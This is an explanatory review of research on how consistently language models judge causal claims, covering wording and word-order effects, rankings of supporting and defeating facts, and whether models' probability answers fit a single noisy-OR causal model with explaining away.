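In *Assessing LLM Reasoning Through Implicit Causal Chain Discovery in Climate Discourse*, Allein, Pineda-Castañeda and colleagues (2025) tested whether models judge causal claims about climate change differently in the active and passive voice. They took 276 cause-and-effect pairs, such as deforestation and the loss of soil nutrients, from posts on Reddit and X. Nine models, including GPT-4o, o1 and DeepSeek R1, filled in the steps between each cause and its effect, which produced more than 80,000 links. The models then judged their own links by answering yes or no to "Does A cause B?" and "Is B caused by A?". They also answered both questions with A and B swapped.

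The researchers measured disagreement between the two voices in two ways. Hamming distance is the share of links that got different answers. Jaccard dissimilarity leaves out the links that got "no" both times. It is one minus the number of links with two yeses, divided by the number with at least one. Both measures are 0 when the answers always match. Here they are for an imaginary model that judges 100 links in each direction:

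| | Stated links | Reversed links |
|---|---|---|
| Yes to both questions | 85 | 35 |
| Yes to the active question only | 5 | 15 |
| Yes to the passive question only | 5 | 15 |
| No to both questions | 5 | 35 |
| Hamming distance | 10/100 = 0.10 | 30/100 = 0.30 |
| Jaccard dissimilarity | 1 − 85/95 = 0.11 | 1 − 35/65 = 0.46 |

For the nine real models, the two measures ranged from 0.09 to 0.24 on stated links and from 0.25 to 0.51 on reversed ones. Allein and colleagues attribute the difference to a position heuristic, a tendency to treat the first event in a sentence as the cause. "Is A caused by B?" puts the true cause first, which might lead a model to say yes. This can't be the whole explanation, because a model that went by position alone would be just as inconsistent on stated links, where "Is B caused by A?" puts the effect first. The models had proposed the stated links themselves,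 so what they had learned and any general bias towards "yes" both favoured answering "yes" on those links.

Chance alone would also produce more inconsistent answers on reversed links, because the models called only about half of them causal, compared with most of the stated links. If a model answered yes at random 90% of the time, its answers to two questions would differ on only 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of links. If it answered yes half the time, they would differ on 50%. The low rates of inconsistency on stated links are therefore weak evidence that the models understood them.

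Some of the reversed links are also true. Warming melts ice, and the darker surface underneath absorbs more heat, which causes more warming. Pollution harms trees, and losing trees can erode soil and pollute rivers. A model given only two short noun phrases can reasonably be uncertain about such links, and rewording the question can easily change an uncertain answer.

### Word order, causal words and padding

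Joshi, Saparov and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Are Prone to Fallacies in Causal Inference*, show more directly how a position heuristic can arise. They trained a small version of Meta's Llama 2 on statements about the timing of invented events. One training set always named the earlier event first ("event1 preceded event2"), and another always named it second ("event2 followed event1"). The researchers then tested whether the model treated the earlier event causing the later one as more likely than the reverse or no link.

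After training on text that named the cause first, the model chose the right cause 92.59% of the time when the test sentence also named the cause first ("X causes Y"), but only 1.85% of the time when it named the effect first ("Y is caused by X"). After training on text that named the effect first, the figures were 0% and 100%, respectively. The model had learned only the order of the names. Mixing both orders into even a tenth of the training data reduced its reliance on order. Ordinary text already contains both orders, so a model trained on it should have a milder form of the problem.

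Experiments with ordinary text find a milder effect. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Cannot Discover Causality, and Should Be Restricted to Non-Decisional Support*, wrote each test passage twice, once with the cause first and once with the effect first. Some passages used explicit causal words such as "because" and "due to", and others used implicit ones such as "trigger" and "contribute to". The six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, generally did better with explicit words. Some did considerably worse when the effect came first, especially with implicit words. Miliani and colleagues also found that the order of events strongly affected the models they tested on "so" and "because".

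The result for order is more informative than the result for causal words. "Contribute to" is a weaker claim than "because", so a model that treats them differently may be responding correctly to the difference in meaning.

Wu and colleagues also padded simple causal statements with extra text. Padding before or after the statement made little difference, but padding between the cause and the effect made the models much less accurate. As the gap grew, up to 150 words or ten extra entities, the models missed more real causes and reported more false ones, mostly by pairing a cause or effect with something mentioned near it. In the researchers' example, a heavy snowfall causes a traffic jam, but sentences about road crews, bus routes and careful pedestrians come in between, and a model may name the pedestrians as the cause. However, some of the padding described intermediate events, which can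 change the right answer. If the passage says that the roads were slippery, a model that names slippery roads as the cause of the jam is not obviously wrong.

Wu and colleagues base their paper's title partly on a theoretical argument. They conclude that language models have no theoretical basis for identifying causes because the models predict each word from the words before it, while a causal graph predicts each variable from its direct causes. This doesn't follow, because the word-by-word breakdown holds, as they note, for any text, which includes text written by a perfect causal reasoner. Only experiments can show how much word order misleads a particular model.

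### Question forms that favour "yes"

In "I was so happy that I cried", happiness caused the crying. "I was so happy that I was freed" has the same form, but being freed caused the happiness. *Constructions Are So Difficult ...* (Zhou, Weissweiler and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 on sentences of both kinds. In the table of GPT-4's accuracy below, part 1 is "I was so happy" and part 2 is "I cried" or "I was freed".

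| Form of the question | "so happy that I cried" | "so happy that I was freed" |
|---|---|---|
| Add "not" before "so", then ask whether part 2 happened | 2% | 61% |
| Is part 1 the cause of part 2? | 84% | 9% |
| Is part 2 the cause of part 1? | 40% | 48% |
| Part 1 because part 2, or part 2 because part 1? | 55% | 79% |

GPT-4 did well on the second form of the question for sentences like the first, but the 9% in the next column shows that it hardly ever said no when it should have. Testing only that form on only those sentences would have missed this problem. GPT-4's scores were more balanced when it had to choose between the two directions, since "yes" was not an option.

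Zhou and colleagues slightly overstate their finding when they conclude that the form with "not" and a similar one push all three models towards "yes" for any sentence. A model that always said yes would have scored 100% on the second kind of sentence, not 61%. The models could also answer "uncertain", which is a reasonable reply to "I was not so happy that I cried. Did I cry?", because the speaker might have cried about something else. The reference answer is "no", so "uncertain" counted as an error.

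*Is ChatGPT a Good Causal Reasoner?* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2023) found a similar contrast on everyday problems. GPT-4 picked the right one of two possible causes or effects 98.1% of the time, but when the researchers turned each option into a separate yes-or-no question, it rejected only 38.5% of the wrong ones. Choosing between two options only requires ranking them, while answering yes or no also requires a threshold for what counts as a cause, and wording can shift that threshold. Gao and colleagues also found that the word used for "cause" affected the answers. Wu and colleagues found that GPT-4o leaned towards "yes", while the older Falcon-40B leaned towards "no".

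### Real names and abstract labels

If a question supplies all the facts needed to answer it, replacing "smoking" and "cancer" with X1 and X2 should not change a model's answer. Yu and Zhou (2026) tested this in *Caliper* using CLadder, a set of yes-or-no questions that come with a causal graph and the relevant probabilities. On questions about interventions, the average accuracy of five small models fell from 61.8% to 54.2%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Large open-weight models from 2025 and 2026 lost 5.0 to 9.8 percentage points.

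The names seem to have helped the models draw on outside knowledge. Accuracy fell by 21.3 points on stories about vaccines and 12.1 on stories about smoking, but rose by 8.8 on stories about water. It hardly changed on questions whose names were already nonsense words. However, the large models had to give only the answer. The problems require arithmetic with several probabilities, so their accuracy might fall less if they could write out their working.

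Changing the names in a question can change its meaning as well as its wording. Yu and Zhou also replaced every noun in two sets of common-sense questions, and accuracy fell much further, but many of these questions have no clear answer without their original nouns. *NoisyCausal* (2026) reports a loss of 17.27 points from shuffling the variable names around a causal graph, compared with 1.76 from switching to a plain-language prompt. Shuffling can put "cancer" where "smoking" belongs, so the graph may contradict what the model has learned about the world.

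### Why did neuron diagrams seem more stable?

Vervoort and Nikolaev (2025), in *Causes in neuron diagrams, and testing causal reasoning in Large Language Models*, found much less sensitivity to wording. Philosophers use neuron diagrams, in which events trigger or block other events, to study difficult cases of causation. In one diagram, C triggers D, which triggers E. A would have triggered E by another route, but C blocks that route. When A and C both happen, C is the cause of E, even though E would have happened without C.

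The original prompts described each diagram with conditionals such as "If C would occur at t1, D would occur at t2". Vervoort and Nikolaev reworded nine of them in plainer language ("C occurs and causes D to occur") and gave them to Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and OpenAI's o3-mini. They report only small changes. Replacing the labels A and B with "Aness" and "Bness" changed nothing.

The most likely reason is that the prompt contains everything needed to answer. A model doesn't have to decide what counts as "pollution" or how strong a link must be, and the letter A, like the nonsense words in CLadder, has no associations that rewording could remove. Step-by-step reasoning may also help, but it can't explain the whole difference, because o1 and DeepSeek R1 also reason step by step and Allein and colleagues still found reasoning models inconsistent.

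The difference may also be smaller than it looks. After the rewording, Gemini got two of the nine diagrams fully or partly wrong that it had previously got right. That is 22%, close to the top of the range for stated climate links, but with only nine diagrams the true rate could be from about 3% to 60%. The paper mentions errors by o3-mini on three reworded diagrams, but o3-mini also got at least three others wrong with the original prompts. If the list of errors is complete, the rewording corrected those. This would be plausible because the new prompts state that C "causes" D, which the originals avoided.

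Most rewording tests on newer models have looked at other kinds of judgment. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026), GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and two other models each gave matching moral verdicts on at least nine of ten reworded pairs. But *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), which included the older GPT-4.1, found that 35.2% of verdicts changed with the format of the task, for example when the model had to explain itself before giving a verdict. Current models may be less sensitive to small changes in a sentence than to changes in the instructions around it.

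### Separating sampling noise from wording effects

Allein and colleagues asked each question once in each voice, so some of the disagreement may have been chance. A model that says yes to a question 70% of the time will contradict itself 42% of the time when asked that question twice in the same words. To separate the effect of wording from chance, a tester has to ask about each claim in several wordings and repeat each wording several times.

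Reworded questions need checking before they are used. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026), a study of what models choose to protect in an emergency, had two judges check that each paraphrase kept the task's meaning and constraints, read naturally and really changed the wording. It excluded any paraphrase that either judge objected to. A negated version is also worth including, because *Prompting from the bench* (2025), which tested 15 models on the ordinary meaning of words, found that the negated question was most often the variant that changed answers the most.

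Suppose a manager wants to know how much a late delivery was to blame for a lost contract. The manager repeatedly asks a model for a rating from 0 to 100, giving it the same account of events in a new conversation each time so that earlier answers can't influence later ones.

| Wording | Ratings | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much did the late delivery contribute to the loss? | 68, 70, 72 | 70.0 | 2.0 |
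| How far was the loss due to the late delivery? | 84, 85, 88 | 85.7 | 2.1 |

The small spread within each row is sampling noise, but the gap between the rows is 15.7 points. The standard error of that gap from sampling noise alone is √(2.0²/3 + 2.1²/3), or about 1.7 points, so the wording clearly matters. Asking the first question a hundred more times would give a very precise average near 70 without revealing that another wording gives 86. Once a few repeats have shown that the noise is low, trying new wordings is more informative than repeating the same one. The manager shouldn't report only the overall average of 78, because the model never gave a rating between 72 and 84.

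A tester can ask "Does A cause B?" twice for every link and calculate the Hamming distance between the two runs, which here is the fraction of yes-or-no answers that differ. If that distance is 0.20, a distance of 0.25 between the active question and the passive one ("Is B caused by A?") is mostly noise.

Setting the temperature to zero does not solve the problem. At each step a model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and at temperature zero it always takes the most probable one. Repeats then come out almost identical, perhaps 70, 70, 70 for one wording and 85, 85, 85 for another. This removes the variation between repeats, but the gap between wordings remains, and the model's underlying probabilities have not changed. If "yes" has a probability of 51%, the answer will be "yes" every time, and a rewording that lowers the probability to 49% will make it "no" every time. A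 drop from 95% to 55% is a much bigger change, but the answer would still be "yes" every time.

Average accuracy can hide changes in individual answers, as it did with ChatGPT's labels for press releases, so testers should also compare answers claim by claim. *Causal Understanding by LLMs* (Lithgow-Serrano, Kanjirangat and Antonucci, 2025) tested how well seven small, older models sorted scientific sentences into four causal categories. Accuracy on the original sentences and on their paraphrases differed by at most 1.3 points. But most of the models scored around 25%, the score expected from guessing, and a model that guesses will keep that score under any wording while changing most of its answers.

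A model that passes all these checks can still be wrong. A model that answers yes to every causal question has a Hamming distance and a Jaccard dissimilarity of 0. A model that ignores the placebo group, as the older GPT models tended to do in Wong's headache problems, would give the same wrong answer whether the problem used the active voice, used the passive voice or renamed the medicine X1.

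## Can a model rank what strengthens or weakens a claim the same way twice?

Rewording a causal question shouldn't change the answer, but adding a fact often should. For example, the claim that an earthquake will push a country's economy into decline looks stronger if rebuilding will be very expensive, and weaker if neighbouring countries later provide enough aid. Researchers call a claim defeasible if further facts can strengthen or weaken it. Such facts are useful for testing models because the tester only needs to know whether a fact should strengthen or weaken the claim, not how strong the claim is.

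### A test of direction

The earthquake example comes from δ-CAUSAL, a dataset that Cui and colleagues built to study defeasible causal claims. Workers on Mechanical Turk wrote cause-and-effect pairs in ten areas, such as health, politics and sports, and then wrote supporters and defeaters for them. The effect had to come months to centuries after the cause, since a long gap leaves more time for something to interfere. Other workers voted on whether each pair and each added fact was valid. The dataset has 8,080 pairs, with 11,245 supporters and as many defeaters. Three experts checked a sample of 200 and accepted more than 92% of the pairs, the supporters and the defeaters.

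Causal strength here means how likely the cause is to lead to the effect. Cui and colleagues checked whether automatic measures of causal strength rise with supporters and fall with defeaters, as they should. They tested two existing measures, CEQ and ROCK, and one of their own, CESAR. CEQ relies on how often words occur together, while ROCK uses methods from causal inference. CESAR scores how closely each word in the cause is associated with each word in the effect, giving more weight to more informative pairs such as "fire" and "burns".

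| Measure | Rose with a supporter | Failed to fall with a defeater |
|---|---|---|
| CEQ | 83.1% | 82.5% |
| ROCK | 32.5% | 31.4% |
| CESAR | 84.6% | 24.2% |
| Perfect measure | 100% | 0% |

CEQ scores usually rose and ROCK scores usually fell, whichever kind of fact the researchers added, so neither measure could tell supporters from defeaters. CESAR did much better, but its training data included similar examples. These were explanations that supported a causal claim, with a target strength of 1.0, and opposite explanations written by ChatGPT, with a target of 0.2. CESAR was right 70.7% of the time on an older set of problems, where it only had to score a true cause–effect pair above a false one. The labels in δ-CAUSAL also give only the direction of each change, so we can't use them to check whether a score moves by the right amount.

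### Ten facts in order

Cui, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Nuance Matters*, used the same dataset, δ-CAUSAL, to test whether language models can keep track of degrees of strength. For each of 1,970 claims, they gave a model one supporter and one defeater and asked it to write two weaker and two stronger versions of each. The same model then had to rank the resulting five supporters and five defeaters, from the fact that weakened the claim most to the one that strengthened it most. "Causal epistemic consistency" is their term for agreement between this ranking and the order of strength the model was asked to produce.

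They measured it partly with Kendall's tau, which compares two orders pair by pair:

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs.

The rank correlation is 1 for identical orders, −1 for reversed ones and about 0 for unrelated ones. The cross-group position score uses only pairs of one supporter and one defeater. It is 1 minus the share of those pairs ranked in the wrong order.

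Take the claim that a late delivery lost a company a contract, with four added facts:

- D2, a strong defeater: the customer had signed with a rival before the delivery was due.
- D1, a weak defeater: the customer had forgiven a late delivery before.
- S1, a weak supporter: the customer had complained about an earlier delay.
- S2, a strong supporter: the cancellation letter gave the delay as the only reason.

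| Model's ranking | Pairs in the right order | Tau | Cross-group score |
|---|---|---|---|
| D2, D1, S1, S2 | 6 of 6 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| D2, S1, D1, S2 | 5 of 6 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| D1, D2, S2, S1 | 4 of 6 | 0.33 | 1.00 |

The last ranking reverses the order of the two defeaters and the order of the two supporters, but its tau is still positive because it correctly separates defeaters from supporters.

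A third measure, the clustering score, is lower the more often a ranking switches between supporters and defeaters. A ranking with all the supporters in one block and all the defeaters in another scores 1, even if the blocks are in the wrong order. Random rankings average about 0.47.

Cui and colleagues tested 21 models, all from 2024 or earlier. These are the results for ten of them, along with random rankings:

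| Model | Tau, supporters | Tau, defeaters | Tau, all ten | Cross-group | Clustering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.509 | 0.381 | 0.688 | 0.941 | 0.957 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.610 | 0.440 | 0.662 | 0.885 | 0.932 |
| GPT-4o | 0.317 | 0.229 | 0.637 | 0.964 | 0.978 |
| GPT-4 | 0.384 | 0.203 | 0.587 | 0.911 | 0.916 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.475 | 0.165 | 0.587 | 0.900 | 0.875 |
| LLaMA3-70B | 0.357 | 0.343 | 0.586 | 0.887 | 0.923 |
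| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.397 | 0.226 | 0.526 | 0.849 | 0.942 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.074 | 0.045 | 0.304 | 0.750 | 0.762 |
| LLaMA2-70B | 0.012 | 0.010 | 0.234 | 0.707 | 0.629 |
| Gemma-2B | −0.021 | 0.001 | −0.002 | 0.502 | 0.468 |
| Random | −0.003 | 0.005 | −0.008 | 0.496 | 0.467 |

Larger models generally did better than smaller ones from the same family, though not on everything. Of Microsoft's three Phi-3 models, the largest had the best overall tau but ordered supporters slightly worse than chance.

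### Why GPT-4o's overall tau flatters it

GPT-4o's overall tau of 0.637 was the third best, but most of it came from telling supporters from defeaters. Ten facts make 45 pairs. Ten of these pairs are both supporters, ten are both defeaters, and the other 25 contain one of each. The overall tau is therefore a weighted average:

tau (all) = [10 × tau (supporters) + 10 × tau (defeaters) + 25 × (2 × cross-group score − 1)] / 45.

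For GPT-4o this gives (3.17 + 2.29 + 23.20) / 45 = 0.637, so separating the two kinds accounts for 81% of the total. A model that separated them perfectly and then shuffled each group at random would average 25/45, or 0.56. GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro and LLaMA3-70B scored only about 0.03 higher.

The taus within each group are easier to interpret as shares of pairs. A tau of 0.317 means that GPT-4o put 66% of supporter pairs in the order it had written them, and 0.229 means 61% for defeaters. Random ordering would get 50%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 80% and 72%. Ranking the 21 models by the average of their two group taus moves GPT-4o from third to seventh, behind LLaMA3-70B. Cui and colleagues recognise that intensity was harder for the models than sorting, but they still cite GPT-4o's overall tau as evidence that closed models beat open ones such as LLaMA3-70B.

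Some of the low scores may come from models misreading the instruction about ranking order. GPT-4 Turbo's clustering score of 0.942 means it nearly always kept supporters and defeaters in separate blocks. When the blocks are completely separate, a list's cross-group score can only be 1 or 0, so the average of 0.849 suggests that the model sometimes put the supporters at the wrong end. It probably ranked those lists backwards, from most strengthening to most weakening, which would also reverse the order inside each group and lower the group taus. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores show a milder version of the same pattern. If it reversed a tenth of its lists, its supporter tau on the rest would be about 0.610 / (0.9 − 0.1), or 0.76.

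### Reading strength from token probabilities

A researcher can estimate causal strength without asking a model for a ranking, by using the probabilities it gives to possible next tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Cui and colleagues joined the cause and one added fact to the effect with a word such as "so", then multiplied the probabilities of the effect's tokens. If the effect were "sales fell", and the model gave "sales" a probability of 0.2 and then "fell" 0.5, the strength would be 0.10. A defeater, which is an added fact that weakens the claim, should lower this number. The number estimates the strength of the cause, not the model's confidence in an answer.

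The researchers could do this only with the ten open models, because the companies behind closed models don't generally let users look up the probability of a text of their choice. The full results, which Cui, Li and colleagues (2024) give in a longer version of the paper, include these overall taus:

| Model | Asked to rank | Probability with "so" | Probability with "because" |
|---|---|---|---|
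| Gemma-2B | −0.002 | 0.192 | 0.107 |
| Gemma-7B | 0.085 | 0.287 | 0.220 |
| LLaMA2-13B | 0.072 | 0.283 | 0.193 |
| LLaMA2-70B | 0.234 | 0.231 | 0.115 |
| Phi-3 Small | 0.347 | 0.243 | 0.040 |
| LLaMA3-70B | 0.586 | 0.302 | 0.176 |

The method helped the Gemma models and the two smaller Llama 2 models, which had ranked the facts at or near random when prompted. It made no real difference to LLaMA2-70B and roughly halved LLaMA3-70B's score. With "so", all ten models scored between about 0.19 and 0.30, regardless of size. Token probabilities therefore seem to carry a weak signal even in small models, but they miss most of what a stronger model can express when prompted.

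Every model did better with "so" than with "because", although the cause came first in both forms: "[cause], so [effect]" and "Because [cause], [effect]". "Therefore", "thus" and "hence" did about as well as "so", while "since" and "as" did about as badly as "because". Cui and colleagues suggest the gap arises because fewer sentences in the training data begin with "because". Phi-3 Small's tau fell from 0.243 to 0.040 when only the joining word changed, so a strength measured this way partly reflects the phrasing.

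The method can also count a strong defeater as a supporter, because it relies on the probability of the effect. If the customer had already signed with a rival, the loss of the contract was more likely, but the late delivery was less to blame for it. One remedy would be to subtract the probability of the effect given the same fact without the cause. The problem may have done little harm on δ-CAUSAL, where the instructions asked for defeaters that count against the effect, but it would matter in a lawsuit.

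A model's output probabilities may also leave out information that it has computed. *Same Evidence, Different Target* (Kong and Li, 2026) used 49 pairs of prompts, with each pair giving the same evidence but asking about two different causal claims. For example, similar past trends in sixth-grade mathematics support comparing two groups of schools on sixth-grade results, but not on ninth-grade results. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, gave the correct answer the highest score on both prompts in only four pairs. A simple classifier trained on the model's scores for all four possible answers got both prompts right in eight pairs, and one trained on the activity inside the network did so in 21. This doesn't show that the model uses the extra information when it answers.

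### Unstable judgment or careless writing?

A mismatch between the two orders could also mean that the model wrote the facts badly. If it writes a "stronger" supporting fact that is actually weaker than the original, a perfect judge would rank the original higher, and the test would count this as an inconsistency.

The example in the longer version of the paper supports this objection. The claim is that John's wish to leave the Democratic Party leads to his becoming a strong Republican months later. The supporters all make the same point, that leaving "might imply", "suggests" or "strongly indicates" a move to the other side. They differ mainly in the strength of their wording, which Sumner and colleagues graded in press releases, rather than in the strength of a cause. In one defeater John becomes an independent politician, and in another he remains an independent voter. It is hard to say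 which makes him less likely to become a strong Republican, so a model that ranked them differently the second time would not be making an obvious mistake. Such near-ties may help explain why the leading models ordered defeaters less consistently than supporters.

Badly written facts can also affect how well a model separates supporters from defeaters. When Cui and colleagues had three experts judge facts that GPT-3.5 wrote for δ-CAUSAL, the experts accepted 88% of its supporters and 84% of its defeaters, compared with 93% and 95% of those people wrote. Some of the bad defeaters simply denied the effect. If the eight model-written facts in the ranking test were equally reliable, about 23% of the supporter–defeater pairs would contain an invalid fact. If half of those pairs were ranked in the wrong order, that would explain about 12 of the 25 percentage points between GPT-3.5 Turbo's cross-group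 score and a perfect one. This is a rough estimate because the prompts were different, but it suggests that badly written facts explain a meaningful part of the shortfall, though not all of it.

The direct way to tell whether the writing or the judgment is at fault is to have a model rank the same ten facts twice, shuffled differently each time. If the two rankings had a tau of 0.9 with each other but only 0.3 with the order of writing, the judgment would be stable and the writing at fault. Cui and colleagues compared one round of writing with one ranking, so their results don't show whether a model would rank the same facts consistently. They also didn't test people, who might struggle to order five similar facts too. Still, anyone who asks a model for the strongest objection to a causal claim has reason to be cautious, because either fault could leave them with a weaker one.

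### Evidence from newer models

No one seems to have repeated the ranking test on models from 2025 or 2026, but newer work has tested whether models respond to added facts in the right direction. Much of it uses everyday inferences instead of causal claims. For example, wet ground and open umbrellas suggest rain, but less strongly if there is a water-splashing festival nearby. *NLI under the Microscope* (Srikanth and Rudinger, 2025) found that GPT-4o could tell strengthening facts from weakening ones about 92% of the time, above the 83.6% reported for people. But the models it tested were less consistent when asked separately about each claim that made up the conclusion.

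Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, asked models for the probability of a conclusion before and after adding one fact. A person wrote the facts, which rules out careless writing by the model. On average, supporting facts raised GPT-6.1 Sol's estimate by 25.9 points and weakening facts lowered it by 24.7. Its estimate moved in the right direction 83% of the time, moved in the wrong direction 9% of the time, and otherwise stayed the same. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash also moved in the right direction on average. Some of the wrong moves may be due to labeling errors, since Jhang judged 20 other facts from the same dataset without seeing the labels and disagreed with three of them. These results suggest that current models are good at judging direction, but the test didn't specify how large each change should be, so it can't show whether they judge degrees of strength any better than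 GPT-4o did.

A model can also recognise a weakening fact without acting on it. *DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) gave models general rules about invented things, then added facts one at a time. When a fact overturned a conclusion that GPT-5-mini had accepted, the model correctly labelled the fact as weakening in 95.4% of cases but gave up the conclusion in only 20.3%. The order of the questions also affected Gemma 4 31B, an open Google model, which recognised 97.0% of such facts when first asked whether the conclusion still held, but only 26.4% when asked about the fact first.

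Reasoning before answering may help with this, at least for some models. Qwen3-32B was 67 percentage points more accurate on facts that supported its current conclusion than on facts that overturned it, but the gap almost disappeared when the model reasoned at length first. In their ranking test, Cui and colleagues told the models to reply with only the numbers of the ten facts, so the models could not write out their reasoning first.

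## Do a model's probability judgments fit one causal model?

A supporter should raise a causal judgment and a defeater should lower it, but this doesn't tell a tester by how much. A causal graph with numbers attached lets a tester check the size of the change, because once we know how common each cause is and how strongly it acts, the rules of probability determine the answer to every other question about the same events. A tester can therefore ask a model many questions about one graph and see whether any single set of strengths fits all the replies, even when nobody knows the correct strengths.

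### Eleven questions about a wet lawn

*Reasoning Strategies and Robustness in Language Models* (Dettki, 2025) explains the idea with an example that the computer scientist Judea Pearl made famous. Rain can make a lawn wet, and so can a sprinkler on a fixed timer. The graph has an arrow from each cause to the wet lawn. Graphs in which two separate causes share an effect are called colliders, because the arrows meet.

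Suppose that it rains on half of all nights, that the sprinkler runs on half of them, and that each wets the lawn with a chance of 0.8 when present. Dew wets the lawn on a tenth of nights regardless. The lawn stays dry only if the dew and every cause that is present all fail to wet it, so

P(wet) = 1 − (1 − *b*)(1 − *m*₁)^C₁ (1 − *m*₂)^C₂.

Here *b* is the background rate, *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the strengths of the two causes, and each C is 1 if that cause is present and 0 if absent. This formula, called noisy-OR, extends the calculation for the gardener's plant food to two causes, and the strengths are causal powers in Cheng's sense. The chance of a wet lawn is 0.10 with neither cause, 1 − (0.9 × 0.2) = 0.82 with one, and 1 − (0.9 × 0.2 × 0.2) = 0.964 with both.

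To reason backwards from the lawn to the rain, we can count nights. In 4,000 nights there will be about 1,000 of each kind:

| | Nights | Wet lawn | Dry lawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rain, sprinkler off | 1,000 | 100 | 900 |
| Rain only | 1,000 | 820 | 180 |
| Sprinkler only | 1,000 | 820 | 180 |
| Rain and sprinkler | 1,000 | 964 | 36 |

The lawn is wet on 2,704 nights, and it rained on 1,784 of them, so a wet lawn raises the probability of rain from 0.50 to 0.66. If we also learn that the sprinkler was off, the probability rises to 820/920, or 0.89. If we instead learn that it was on, the probability falls from 0.66 to 964/1,784, or 0.54. The sprinkler already accounts for the wet grass, so we have less reason to think it rained, an effect called explaining away. *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (2026) defines explaining away as the drop from 0.66 to 0.54,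 but the main studies of language models measure the larger gap between 0.89 and 0.54.

If nobody has looked at the lawn, knowing whether the sprinkler ran leaves the probability of rain at 0.50. This follows from the causal Markov condition, which says that once we know a variable's direct causes, only its effects carry further information about it. In this graph, rain has no causes and the sprinkler is not one of its effects, so the two are independent. The condition holds only if the graph is right. If a sensor turned the sprinkler off in wet weather, a running sprinkler would be good evidence of a dry night.

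The eleven questions in the experiments below have this form. These are the answers for the lawn:

| What is known | Asked about | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Neither, one or both causes present | Wet lawn | 0.10, 0.82, 0.964 |
| Sprinkler off or on | Rain | 0.50, 0.50 |
| Wet lawn; sprinkler off, unknown or on | Rain | 0.89, 0.66, 0.54 |
| Dry lawn; sprinkler off, unknown or on | Rain | 0.17, 0.17, 0.17 |

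Three numbers (the background rate, the shared strength and the shared prior) determine all eleven answers. If a model answers the relevant questions with 0.10, 0.82 and 0.50, those replies fix the rest. A later answer of 0.80 for the chance of rain when the lawn is wet and the sprinkler was on would contradict them, although 0.80 would be reasonable by itself.

### More than 20 models and 48 students

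Dettki and colleagues put such questions to more than 20 models, using stories that psychologists had given to 48 students at New York University. In one story, high urbanization and low interest in religion each cause high socio-economic mobility. The other stories were about the weather and the economy. All the stories stated that each cause could produce the effect independently, but none gave frequencies or strengths, so there were no correct numbers to compare the answers with. The psychologists also reversed some of the variables, so other students read that high urbanization causes *low* mobility.

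The models took eight versions of the test at temperature zero, answering on a scale from 0 to 100. The variables kept their real names or had them replaced with random ten-character strings. The prompt was either clean or padded with irrelevant text, such as mock Latin or a sentence from another story. The model gave a number directly or wrote out its reasoning first (a chain of thought). The students saw only the clean version with real names.

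For each model, the researchers searched for the background rate, strengths and prior that came closest to its answers. They also fitted the answers to ten of the eleven questions, predicted the answer to the remaining one, and repeated this for each question. The score for these predictions, R², is 1 if they are perfect and 0 if they are no better than always predicting the average answer. The fits below, from Dettki, are for direct answers to the original stories. The last column shows the gap that the fitted numbers imply between the "wet lawn" answer with the other cause absent and the one with it present.

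| | Background rate | Strength | Prior | R² on held-out questions | Implied explaining away |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 0.24 | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.94 | 0.19 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.00 | 0.98 | 0.48 | 1.00 | 0.51 |
| GPT-5, medium reasoning | 0.03 | 0.88 | 0.45 | 0.95 | 0.48 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.19 | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.94 | 0.28 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.02 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.46 | 0.28 | 0.04 |

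Most models were more rule-like than the students, treating the stated causes as nearly sufficient and leaving little room for other causes. Subtracting the background rate from the strength gives 0.39 for the students and 0.98 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The result is negative for GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, because its answers implied that the effect would usually happen without the stated causes.

Most models also explained away more strongly than the students did. In *Causal Strengths and Leaky Beliefs*, which covers the same stories, 27 of 30 models showed the effect and 24 showed more of it than the students. The 30 include some models more than once, at different reasoning settings. The students' own effect was weak by either estimate, zero in that paper and about 0.10 in the 2026 paper and the thesis.

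Much of the difference between people and models comes from what they assumed about the causes, so the models' larger gaps don't simply show better reasoning. Anyone who thinks that an effect almost never happens without one of two causes has to explain away strongly, because once the effect has happened, ruling out one cause makes the other nearly certain. Someone who allows for other causes should explain away less. It is therefore fairer to compare the students' 0.10 with the 0.19 that their own fitted strengths imply than with Gemini 2.5 Pro's 0.51. The students still explained away only about half as much as those strengths imply.

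The results for independence are easier to interpret, because the two causes should be independent whatever their strengths. Most models gave about the same probability for one cause whether the other was present or absent, but the students rated a cause as more likely when the other was present. Real knowledge about, say, cities and religion probably doesn't explain the students' ratings, because the reversed stories would have pushed their answers in the opposite direction. Eight of the models in *Causal Strengths and Leaky Beliefs* also violated independence when they answered directly. Writing out their reasoning reduced the violations for most of them but increased them for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

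Irrelevant text disrupted the models' judgments more than random names did. It made their answers harder to fit with one set of causal strengths, weakened explaining away in many models, and led to more violations of independence. Reasoning before answering reversed much of this and made the weaker models' answers more like the students'. For Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on the original stories, it raised the rank correlation with the students from 0.34 to 0.85, about as high as any model reached. Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers hardly changed across the eight versions.

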